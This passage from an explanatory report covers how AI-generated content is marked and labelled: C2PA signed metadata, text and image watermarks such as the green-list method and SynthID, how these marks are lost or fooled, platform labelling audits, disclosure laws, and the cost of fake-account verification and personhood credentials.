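The signer is usually a product or service, not a person. According to C2PA, the main signature has identified only the software or device that made the claim since version 2.0 of the standard. A person can stay anonymous or add a separate signed statement of identity, which may use a pseudonym. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats this statement as an independent signal. This arrangement protects a dissident who publishes a signed photograph. It also means that when an account claiming to belong to a nurse in Ohio posts a picture, a valid signature from a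 phone doesn't show that the claim is true.

How reliable the statements are depends on where they were signed. On a company's servers, trained administrators control the software and the keys. On a home computer, the owner can replace any program, including the one that writes the statements, so false statements may carry a valid signature. Young and colleagues consider phones easier to secure than computers. Version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing environment was, but at the time of their report nobody had settled how to explain this to viewers.

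A missing credential shows nothing about a file, because most files have never had one. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some recent cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon can sign pictures, but older devices cannot. Young and colleagues warn that people may grow suspicious of unsigned footage as signed files become more common. That suspicion would hurt witnesses who film human rights abuses with whatever phone they have.

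The standard covers almost no text posts, because it applies to text only in files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. Someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a post on X copies only the words, so any mark has to be in the words themselves.

### Hiding a signal in the choice of words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the green-list method, the easiest text watermark to understand, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random, but the same previous token always gives the same lists. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model chooses them more often when several words would do.

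A checker who knows the procedure can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a post, without running the language model at all. Someone writing without the watermark would hit green tokens only by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that expectation:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green tokens, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count would vary in unmarked text.

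Suppose half the vocabulary is green (*γ* = 0.5) and the checker requires a *z* of 4. A 30-token post would have about 15 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.74. To be flagged, it would need 15 + 4 × 2.74 ≈ 26 green tokens, or 87% of the post. A 300-token text would have about 150 by chance, with a standard deviation of 8.66, and would need 185, or 62%. Random variation is smaller relative to the length of a longer text, so a much weaker preference for green tokens is enough.

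A threshold of 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, whichever model people used to write the unmarked text. That is less than half the limit of one in 13,000 from the earlier million-post example. No general text detector has shown such a low rate on short posts.

A short watermarked post may not reach the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a small language model to generate 200-token continuations of news-like text, with half the vocabulary on the green list. On average, almost 160 of the 200 tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the texts. If each token in a 30-token post had the same 80% chance of being green, only about a quarter of such posts would reach the required 26 green tokens.

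A shorter green list could improve those odds, because a surplus of green tokens is then more surprising. In an example with a quarter of the vocabulary on the list, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, where chance would give nine. Pooling an account's posts, as with detector scores, could also help. Ten 30-token posts provide nearly as much evidence as one 300-token text if the operator used the same watermarked model for all of them and did not rewrite its output.

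The mark is also weaker when the model has less choice of words. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", nearly any writer or model will continue with "dog", whichever list the word is on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that most of the watermarked passages their detector missed were predictable, typically memorised text that the model had reproduced. Translation and light editing also restrict word choice, so they probably leave a weaker mark than free writing.

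Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", someone who repeats the full name adds a green token to the count each time. Detectors can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once, which matters on social media because people repeat names, slogans and hashtags.

### SynthID's tournament

Google marks text from its Gemini chatbot with a different method, SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which chooses each token through a small knockout tournament.

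Suppose the model has written "My electricity bill has". A simple three-round version works like this:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, called a seed.

2. It draws eight candidates for the next word according to the model's own probabilities. A likely word such as "doubled" may appear several times.

3. Three scoring functions use the seed to give every candidate word a 0 or a 1.

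4. The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher score from the first function goes through, and ties are settled at random.

5. The four winners meet again under the second function, and the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next word.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the scores, then averages them over all tokens and functions. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, because the functions assign zeros and ones at random. Watermarked text should average higher, because the generation process tended to favor tokens with high scores.

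Dathathri and colleagues normally used 30 rounds. More rounds add more evidence per token, but each adds less than the one before. Running 30 rounds directly would require over a billion candidates for every token, but the software can get the same effect by adjusting the model's probabilities round by round, as *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, explains.

With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all possible seeds, which helps preserve the quality of the writing. Google compared users' feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from the watermark.

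Like the green list, SynthID-Text needs a reasonably long text and a model with some freedom in its wording. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next word, which leaves less room for the signal. Progress in language models may therefore weaken text watermarks and also make ordinary detection harder.

### Watermarks in images and video

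An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a short post, because software can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network, the encoder, adds a watermark to the finished image and another, the decoder, checks for it later. The encoder works on the output of any image model, and by October 2025 Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

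The watermark also carries a short string of data, called a payload. The version Google offers to other companies can hide 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. That is enough to identify the company whose system made the picture, or to point to a fuller record in a database, but far too little to hold the whole record.

Gowal and colleagues tested this version on 10,000 photographs and 30 common changes, including compression, colour changes, noise, overlays and cropping. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. The corresponding rates for the best competing watermark were 90.62% and 83.37%. These are the developer's own results for everyday changes, and they don't measure resistance to someone who is trying to remove the mark.

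Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false detections per million unmarked pictures. Google can reduce this risk by letting the decoder abstain when a picture's score doesn't clearly match those of either known marked or known unmarked examples.

Checking every upload for watermarks would take a lot of computing, and a platform would need a separate decoder for each type. It would also have to support old versions of each watermark, since a picture marked in 2023 keeps that year's version for as long as people share it.

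### How marks get lost

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, and it can be lost without any intent to deceive. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's manifest, and some platforms discard metadata when users upload a picture. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, reports that C2PA metadata still often disappears during editing or uploading.

A platform can also miss metadata that is still there. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, describes a March 2026 test by Indicator in which Google and OpenAI both recorded AI use in a C2PA manifest. But they used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. Meta recorded the same information in an older, unsigned metadata field, which LinkedIn did not read. Unsigned fields are also weaker evidence, because anyone can edit them without breaking a signature.

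Watermarks usually last longer, but how well they survive depends on the product and the edit. Reuters tested Meta's watermark, Content Seal, on 40 images from the company's Muse Image generator, according to GDN Online. Meta's checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. According to the EBU, Meta told Reuters that the checker was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. People may crop a group picture that heavily to post one face.

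Watermarks are harder to protect against deliberate removal than against ordinary distortion. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly, with little damage to the image or sound. Another study they cite found that AI image editing broke watermarks built to withstand ordinary distortion. A public checker can make removal easier, because attackers can see which of their attempts worked. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys before a company opens its checker to everyone. If the checker stays private, however, journalists and smaller platforms cannot use it.

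Text watermarks are much more fragile, because a paraphrase replaces the words that carry the signal. Local edits do limited damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that changing 200 tokens of a fully green 1,000-token text in the most harmful way would still leave a *z* of 6.3. Full rewriting does far more damage. *SAMark* (2026) tested SynthID-Text on two collections of longer passages, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught at least 99% of the untouched texts and between about 23% and 59% after various kinds of rewriting.

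Those figures come from researchers promoting their own watermark, which puts the signal in the meaning of sentences instead of individual words. It had the highest detection rates in most of their tests. If the result holds in practice, paraphrasing would become less of a problem, but a text would still need enough sentences for the signal to be detected.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found even larger losses. Paraphrasing removed SynthID's watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which a detector had first found it, and removed the green-list watermark from every text in which it had been detected. The same paper cites an earlier test in which SynthID's detection rate fell to 50% after paraphrasing and to 23% after translation. An operation that drafts in one language and posts in another could therefore remove the watermark unintentionally.

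The forensic test used an open toolkit's version of SynthID, not Google's own detector. That version performed poorly even on untouched watermarked texts, placing 80% of them in an "uncertain" range, whereas *SAMark* reported near-perfect detection. Different settings and thresholds probably explain much of the gap. Both tests still found that rewriting destroys most of the signal. Longer texts help somewhat. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that, after paraphrasing or translation, the signal from its own watermark became stronger again in longer texts.

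### False and misleading marks

A mark on the wrong content can do more harm than a missing one, because people have reason to trust it. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, only weeks after Nikon had introduced the signing feature, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signature algorithm worked as intended, but a flaw in the camera let it sign an image it had not taken.

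Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but checking tools continued to accept the pictures because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned on that check, his pictures correctly failed. Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's online service since the suspension could still sign new images. A platform that reads credentials therefore has to turn on revocation checks and keep its trust list current.

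Revocation must also cover the right dates. Under C2PA's rules, a manifest can stay valid after its certificate expires or is revoked if a trusted time-stamp proves that it was signed earlier. That makes sense if the key was stolen last week, but it would not protect against a camera that was flawed from the day the feature launched.

An accurate mark can mislead too. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to erase a litter bin from a genuine photograph of police beating a protester. The tool will correctly record that AI changed the picture, and a checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" will help anyone who wants to dismiss the beating as fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack when it is done deliberately. They recommend that checkers show which area changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original, so viewers can see that the edit affected only the bin.

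Watermark detectors also flag text that has no watermark. In the forensic test of the open SynthID version, the detector found a watermark in 10 of 184 unmarked human texts that a program had paraphrased. The true error rate for such texts could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. *TextSeal* warns that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation, and favors a *z*-test over SynthID's trained detector, partly because the latter depends on its training texts.

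### Content that never carried a mark

Many tools add no mark, or mark only some of their output. OpenAI now puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT and its other services, but images made before it adopted the watermark don't have one. OpenAI does not list plain text among the formats its public checker supports, so the checker would not help with the short comments that made up much of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign.

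A company can watermark text from its models in one service but not in another. In 2024, Google applied its SynthID-Text watermark on Gemini's website and app. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested text from Gemini 1.5 Flash obtained through the programming interface, which automated accounts would normally use, and found no sign of the watermark. This agreed with Google's own description. Google may have changed this since, but anyone relying on a watermark needs to know exactly which services add it.

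Open-weight models leave a more lasting gap, because whoever runs the model decides whether to mark its output. SynthID-Text works in the step that picks each word, and SynthID-Image works on the finished picture, so neither is part of the model itself. Laws now require many AI companies to mark their output, but a company cannot enforce this on other people's computers. This gap includes the agent-run accounts linked to groups in Iran, China and Israel.

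Marking therefore works best on people who aren't trying to hide anything and on careless operators. There are more careless operators than it may seem. Those who leave their prompts in published articles, as DC Weekly's operators did, may well post a marked picture without checking it.

### Combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Each type of mark fails under different conditions. Signed metadata can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark holds very little but often survives a screenshot. A fingerprint stays in the company's database, so nobody can strip it from the file. The fingerprints used here are soft hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly, whereas the hash in a manifest changes completely.

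Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and false matches become more common as the database grows. Storage is expensive, and a person may need to compare the pictures before anyone relies on a match. Gowal and colleagues point out that fingerprints tend to produce false matches while watermarks tend to produce misses, so the two methods complement each other. A company can require both a fingerprint match and a watermark before it accepts that its system made a picture.

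The table shows what a checker might find if a company had used all three and linked them in its records:

| What happened to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed it | Valid | Found | Matches |
| Someone removed only the metadata | Missing | Found, and leads to a stored manifest that fits the file | Matches |
| A platform compressed it, or a user took a screenshot | Usually missing | Often found, but the stored hash no longer fits | Usually matches |
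| Someone removed the watermark | Usually missing | Missing | May match |
| Someone put its watermark on an unrelated photograph | Missing | Found, but leads to the wrong record | Does not match that record |
| An open-weight model made it without marks | Missing | Missing | No record |

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results for media that a company had generated and signed on secure servers. Only 20 gave high confidence, and a fingerprint alone was never enough. In all 20, either the file had a valid manifest whose hash matched, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

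The second situation is less common on social media than it might seem, because the hash has to match the file exactly and most platforms compress uploads. A compressed copy may still carry the watermark, which is good evidence of where the picture came from, but the checker can no longer rule out that someone also changed a face or a street sign. Platforms could avoid much of this loss by checking the file before compressing it and keeping the result with the post.

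Young and colleagues propose showing the public only high-confidence results and reserving weaker ones for investigators. That seems right for claims that a file is unaltered, but it may be too strict for the simpler finding that an AI tool produced a picture, since a strong watermark can support that finding even after compression.

Young and colleagues expect that capable attackers, such as governments, can defeat all three methods. Text also has no good equivalent of the fingerprint. A company could store everything its chatbot writes and search the archive for a suspicious post, but Dathathri and colleagues note that this would mean keeping every user's conversations, which would put privacy at risk.

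Signed metadata can help expose some false captions on genuine photographs. For example, a signed capture date could reveal that a picture presented as new is old, if the camera recorded one and every platform the picture passed through preserved it.

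## Putting labels in front of users

People scrolling through a feed cannot see a picture's signed metadata or watermark. These marks help viewers only if the platform finds them and shows a label. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all label some images and videos automatically, but each also misses files that carry a standard mark.

### From upload to label

The person who uploads a generated video gets the first chance to label it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared four platforms' rules in August 2026. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube required uploaders to disclose realistic generated video, although Instagram's rule left out still images. X offered a label but did not require it. On Instagram and TikTok, where the researchers could see who had added each label, creators had added about 40% of them.

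Advertisers seem much less willing to disclose AI use. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, checked ad files from 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram. It flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media, and only two of those disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Even if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-made files, only about a tenth of its flags would be errors. Some of the correctly flagged files may have had only minor retouching that didn't need a label, but that is unlikely to explain a disclosure rate this close to zero.

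Next, the platform checks the flood video for marks that an AI generator may have left. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, lists nine that say they look for such marks, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. If the platform finds a mark, it can add a label even if the uploader disclosed nothing.

If a post has no mark, the platform can run a detector. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label the system added, but not one based on stronger evidence. This lets someone with genuine footage correct a false alarm at once, but it also lets a dishonest uploader remove a correct label, so these labels offer little protection against deliberate deception.

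Finally, the platform decides where the label goes. TikTok and X show every label on the post itself. Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' collection, viewers could see 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's without opening the description.

### What the audits found

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and posted it on eight platforms using the default settings. They first confirmed that the video carried Content Credentials, the industry's marking standard. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description notice that read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One video can't establish a success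 rate for any platform, but the result showed that the standard was barely reaching viewers.

That month, Indicator published a much larger audit. Over three weeks, its reporters made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

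Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten popular AI tools, posted them from a new account and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the eight files that were videos.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
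|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the auditors used different generators and the second test was small. But Instagram's rise is too large to be chance alone. In September, Instagram labelled images from Google and OpenAI as well as Meta's own.

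These tests all used files straight from the generator, posted by people who didn't try to hide that they were AI-generated. To see what happens in ordinary feeds, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for terms such as "war", "storm", "migrants" and "trump". They examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand and judged 43 to be deepfakes in the EU's broad sense, which includes realistic places and events as well as people. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform label.

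That is 33%, though with so few posts the true rate could be from about 20% to nearly 50%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. In their hand-checked sample of 500 posts, five that they had not classified as generated carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in that sample had a median of 160,000 views, so at least some of the unlabeled ones had an audience.

None of these audits tested plain text, so they show nothing about short generated comments.

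### Where the labels were lost

Many labels were lost in March because generators and platforms used different kinds of metadata. LinkedIn missed Meta's files and Pinterest missed Google's. Each platform could therefore read marks from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. According to IPTC, Instagram appeared to check the older metadata field that Meta uses but not Content Credentials, so it missed files from Google and OpenAI. Meta's generator still did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta helps run the coalition behind them.

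Six months later, the problem was smaller but had not gone away. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. The researchers posted these 15 files 52 times in all, and the platforms failed to label 18 of the uploads. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files even though they carried Content Credentials. The platforms could clearly read such marks, so labelling these 18 uploads did not require better detectors.

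Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials but sometimes use them only internally rather than showing them to users. Indicator also found that the outcome in March depended partly on which device its reporter had used to post the file.

A label can also be lost when a file moves to another platform. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, the platforms had removed most of the original metadata, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read had survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file, as signed metadata. If other platforms did the same, the flood video would keep its label when someone saved it from one app and posted it on another, unless a screenshot or an edit removed it.

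### When the label is too broad

In 2024, Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata recorded the use of an AI tool. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched.

In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users can tap for an explanation. Later that year it moved the label for pictures that AI had only edited into the post's menu. Instagram still used "AI info" in August 2026, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, and some posts carried only the words "Likely made with AI" in the description.

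The new wording, "AI info", is fairer to photographers but less useful to everyone else, because it can appear both on a photo with a speck of dust removed and on an image of a flood that never happened. TikTok's labels can distinguish the two cases, since a user who taps one may see either "AI-modified" or "AI-generated". That distinction would be more useful on the post itself, but to make it reliably, a platform needs metadata that records what the tool did.

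Appeals are another way to correct mistakes, but few platforms advertise them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found three platforms, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube, that told users they could not remove AI labels themselves, and only one of them offered an appeal.

### What labels do to viewers

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes an earlier experiment in which all ten label designs tested led people to believe that the content was generated or edited with AI, but people trusted some designs more than others.

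Knowing that AI wrote an argument does not seem to make it less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. Most people believed the label they saw, so disbelief in the labels does not explain the result.

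A British experiment did find some effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of 3,861 people, drawn at random from the population. Half of them saw a policy article with an AI label. They rated the article as less accurate and were less interested in the policy than the other participants, but supported it just as much. The results of the two experiments differ somewhat on whether a label reduces trust in a text, but in both, the label did little to change opinions about the policy.

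Both experiments used a single message arguing a position. An astroturfing campaign relies more on how many people appear to agree, which neither experiment tested. AI labels on forty comments might make them look much less like the views of forty angry households, even if each argument stayed as persuasive. But platforms would need to label short text posts, and they have no reliable way to do that.

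A vivid fake can also influence people despite a warning. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person, including some who accepted that the video was fake.

Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes* cites a 2024 study in which labels on AI-manipulated media reduced belief in the claims, and "manipulated" or "false" reduced it more than labels that only described how the content was made. But a platform cannot simply switch to these stronger words, because "false" requires a fact-check, while metadata can support "AI-generated". Research reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also found that viewers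 tend to take "manipulated" as an accusation of deliberate deception, which would make it a worse label than "Made with AI" for a retouched wedding photograph.

Labels on some posts can also change how people judge the rest. In the main experiment of *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with more than 1,300 participants in the United States and Europe, people relied too heavily on the labels. They became less likely to believe true claims shown with a labelled AI image, and more likely to believe false claims shown with an unlabelled, human-made image. The second effect helps anyone who puts a false caption on a real photograph. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other recent research suggesting that unlabelled, misleading generated content can gain credibility in the same way.

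Partial labelling could make unlabelled fakes more believable, for example if platforms label most harmless AI images but only a third of realistic fakes about wars and elections. Nobody has measured how large this effect is on a live platform, where people scroll faster and may not notice labels. A platform could reduce the risk by explaining that an unlabelled post may still be AI-generated, though users can easily miss that message too.

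Honest creators may also lose some of their audience when they disclose AI use. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement fell on labelled posts, although it did not change in the experiment with ten designs. If the fall is real, creators have a reason not to disclose. Fast Company Middle East argues that platforms also have a reason to keep labels small, because AI content is cheap to make and keeps people scrolling.

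### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the work between the company that provides an AI system and the person or organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the main duties under Article 50:

- **Providers must mark.** Companies that offer generators must put a machine-readable mark in generated text, images, audio and video.
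- **Deployers must disclose.** Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell viewers so, in a way they can see or hear without special tools. The same applies to AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
- **Bots must identify themselves.** Providers must design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI system. This includes bots on social networks.

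These duties began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the marking and disclosure duties. The European Commission announced the final version in June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The code also includes standard EU icons, which Rijsbosch and colleagues would like platforms to adopt so that labels look the same everywhere.

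Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not require a platform to label what its users post. The European Commission treats a platform that only hosts content as neither a provider nor a deployer of AI, but encourages it to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one optional measure.

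Private individuals are exempt from the disclosure duty too, even if they post deepfakes on social media. If a teenager made the flood video for fun, the AI company would have to mark it, but the teenager would not have to disclose anything and the platform would have no specific duty to show a label. Thousands of people could watch the video without being told it was AI-generated, and without anyone necessarily having broken the law.

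Other countries put more of the burden on platforms. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, reports that China and India, like the EU and New York, now require labels on some advertisements, but several of these laws reach well beyond advertising:

| Place | Who must mark generated files | Who must show users a notice | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AI companies with more than a million monthly users | Large platforms must show provenance data that they find in a file | August 2026 for AI companies; January 2027 for platforms |
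| China | AI services | AI services, and platforms that find a mark or other signs of generation | September 2025 |
| India | Services that offer generation tools | Large platforms, which must ask uploaders and check their answers | February 2026 |
| South Korea | AI companies | AI companies, with clearer notices for realistic fakes | January 2026 |

China's approach comes closest to covering the full chain from generator to viewer, because it places duties on both the AI service and the platform. California's law will address the failure The Washington Post found in 2025, when all eight platforms discarded the credentials. The law covers images, audio and video but not text.

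Influence operators can ignore most of this. An account called Emily Hart posed as a young American supporter of Donald Trump. It attracted thousands of followers, and some of its posts had millions of views. The person behind it was a 22-year-old male medical student in India who used Google's Gemini, according to Fast Company Middle East. He earned thousands of dollars a month from the persona.

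An account like his would now appear to fall under Article 50 if he expected Europeans to see it. The Commission counts regular income as professional activity, treats realistic invented people as possible deepfakes, and applies the duty to deployers abroad who foresee an audience in the EU. But a regulator would have to identify him and then collect a fine from someone in another country. The public learned his identity because he confessed to Wired. A state-backed team would be harder to identify, and its government would be unlikely to help the regulator.

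The duty on providers is harder for such an operator to avoid, because Google has to mark Gemini's pictures whoever asks for them. A platform that reads the mark can label the post without the operator's cooperation. This stops working if the operator runs an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output. The EU's marking duty covers complete open-source AI systems, but Article 50 doesn't require someone who publishes only a model to build marking into it.

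## Making accounts costly and limiting how much they post

An influence operation can deceive people without publishing any generated content. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) gives the example of many AI-run accounts that push an agenda only by reposting what real people have written. Detectors and labels don't help against this, but a platform can make accounts harder to obtain in bulk and limit how much each one posts.

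### What the checks prove

Most platforms ask for a phone number at sign-up. They text a one-time code to the number, and the user enters the code. This shows that somebody could read messages sent to that number, but one operator can control thousands of numbers.

Newer checks use the user's device. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer, and its owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The site can verify that somebody unlocked the key, but not whether the same person has also unlocked keys for fifty other accounts.

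To stop astroturfing, a platform needs to know whether several accounts belong to the same person. Testing whether a human is present doesn't reveal this, because one person running a hundred accounts under fake identities could pass the test on every account. Government ID can expose the duplicates, because the platform can compare names and document numbers, but it also tells the platform who everyone is. Adler and colleagues instead propose a personhood credential, which shows that the holder is a person who has not used up their allowance of accounts on a site, without revealing who they are.

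| Check | What passing it shows | Main weakness | Who it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Somebody had access to a number | Numbers are cheap in bulk | People who don't want an account tied to their phone |
| Payment | Somebody could pay | Operators with a budget can pay too, and virtual cards get round one-card limits | People on low incomes |
| Passkey or face unlock | Somebody unlocked a device | One person can pass for many accounts | People with old or shared devices |
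| Selfie video | A face appeared on camera | AI can generate the face | People unwilling to hand over biometric data |
| Government ID | The user presented a document in a particular name | AI can fake a selfie with a licence | Anonymous speakers and people without papers |
| Personhood credential | A person within the site's limit approved the account | People can lend or rent their credentials | People whom no issuer will serve |

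CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask users to read distorted letters or pick out pictures, are now weak evidence that a user is human. AI systems can solve them, or bots can send them to workers who are paid a fraction of a cent for each one.

### The price of a phone code

Some businesses use banks of SIM cards to receive verification codes for customers who want fake accounts, so phone verification has a market price. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed a year of these prices, up to July 2025, in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). The team also launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which publishes daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* (Particle.news).

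A verification code cost an average of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices varied much more by country, averaging $0.08 across all platforms in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the United States. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

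When the researchers used bought codes to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk for business use. Many platforms recognise and block these numbers. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would raise the effective price of an eight-cent code to about 38 cents. SIM cards from ordinary carriers are much harder for platforms to identify because their numbers look like any other customer's.

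A country's strict SIM rules don't protect its citizens on every platform. An operator can target Japanese voters on Facebook with an account registered using another country's number. But on WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see an account's number, including its country code, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

The researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the rises to demand from influence operations, which is plausible, but prices alone cannot show who was buying or why.

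Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers used to register accounts. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers withdrew Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. It had not yet taken effect when the *Science* paper came out that December, so the index can be used to test the law's effect by comparing the market before and after.

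### One credential per person

A personhood credential has to meet two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can link that person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. A typical design works like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they exist and have no credential from it already. A tax authority, for instance, could issue one for each tax number. This step relies on something that happened offline, such as a visit or the issue of a passport, because AI cannot turn up in person.

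2. The issuer signs a credential, and the person's phone stores it with a secret number.

3. When the person opens an account, the phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the phone holds a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal which one.

4. The phone also combines the secret number with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym on that site and an unrelated one everywhere else.

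Suppose a platform allows one verified account per credential. If an operator tries to open a second account with the same credential, the platform recognizes the pseudonym and refuses. If the platform suspends the operator's account, it can block new accounts under that pseudonym without learning the operator's name.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single institution can shut somebody out of online life. One person can therefore hold several credentials. With four issuers and a limit of three accounts per credential, a person could run twelve verified accounts. An operation with 1,000 accounts would then need the credentials of at least 84 people, whereas one employee could set up all 1,000 with phone codes.

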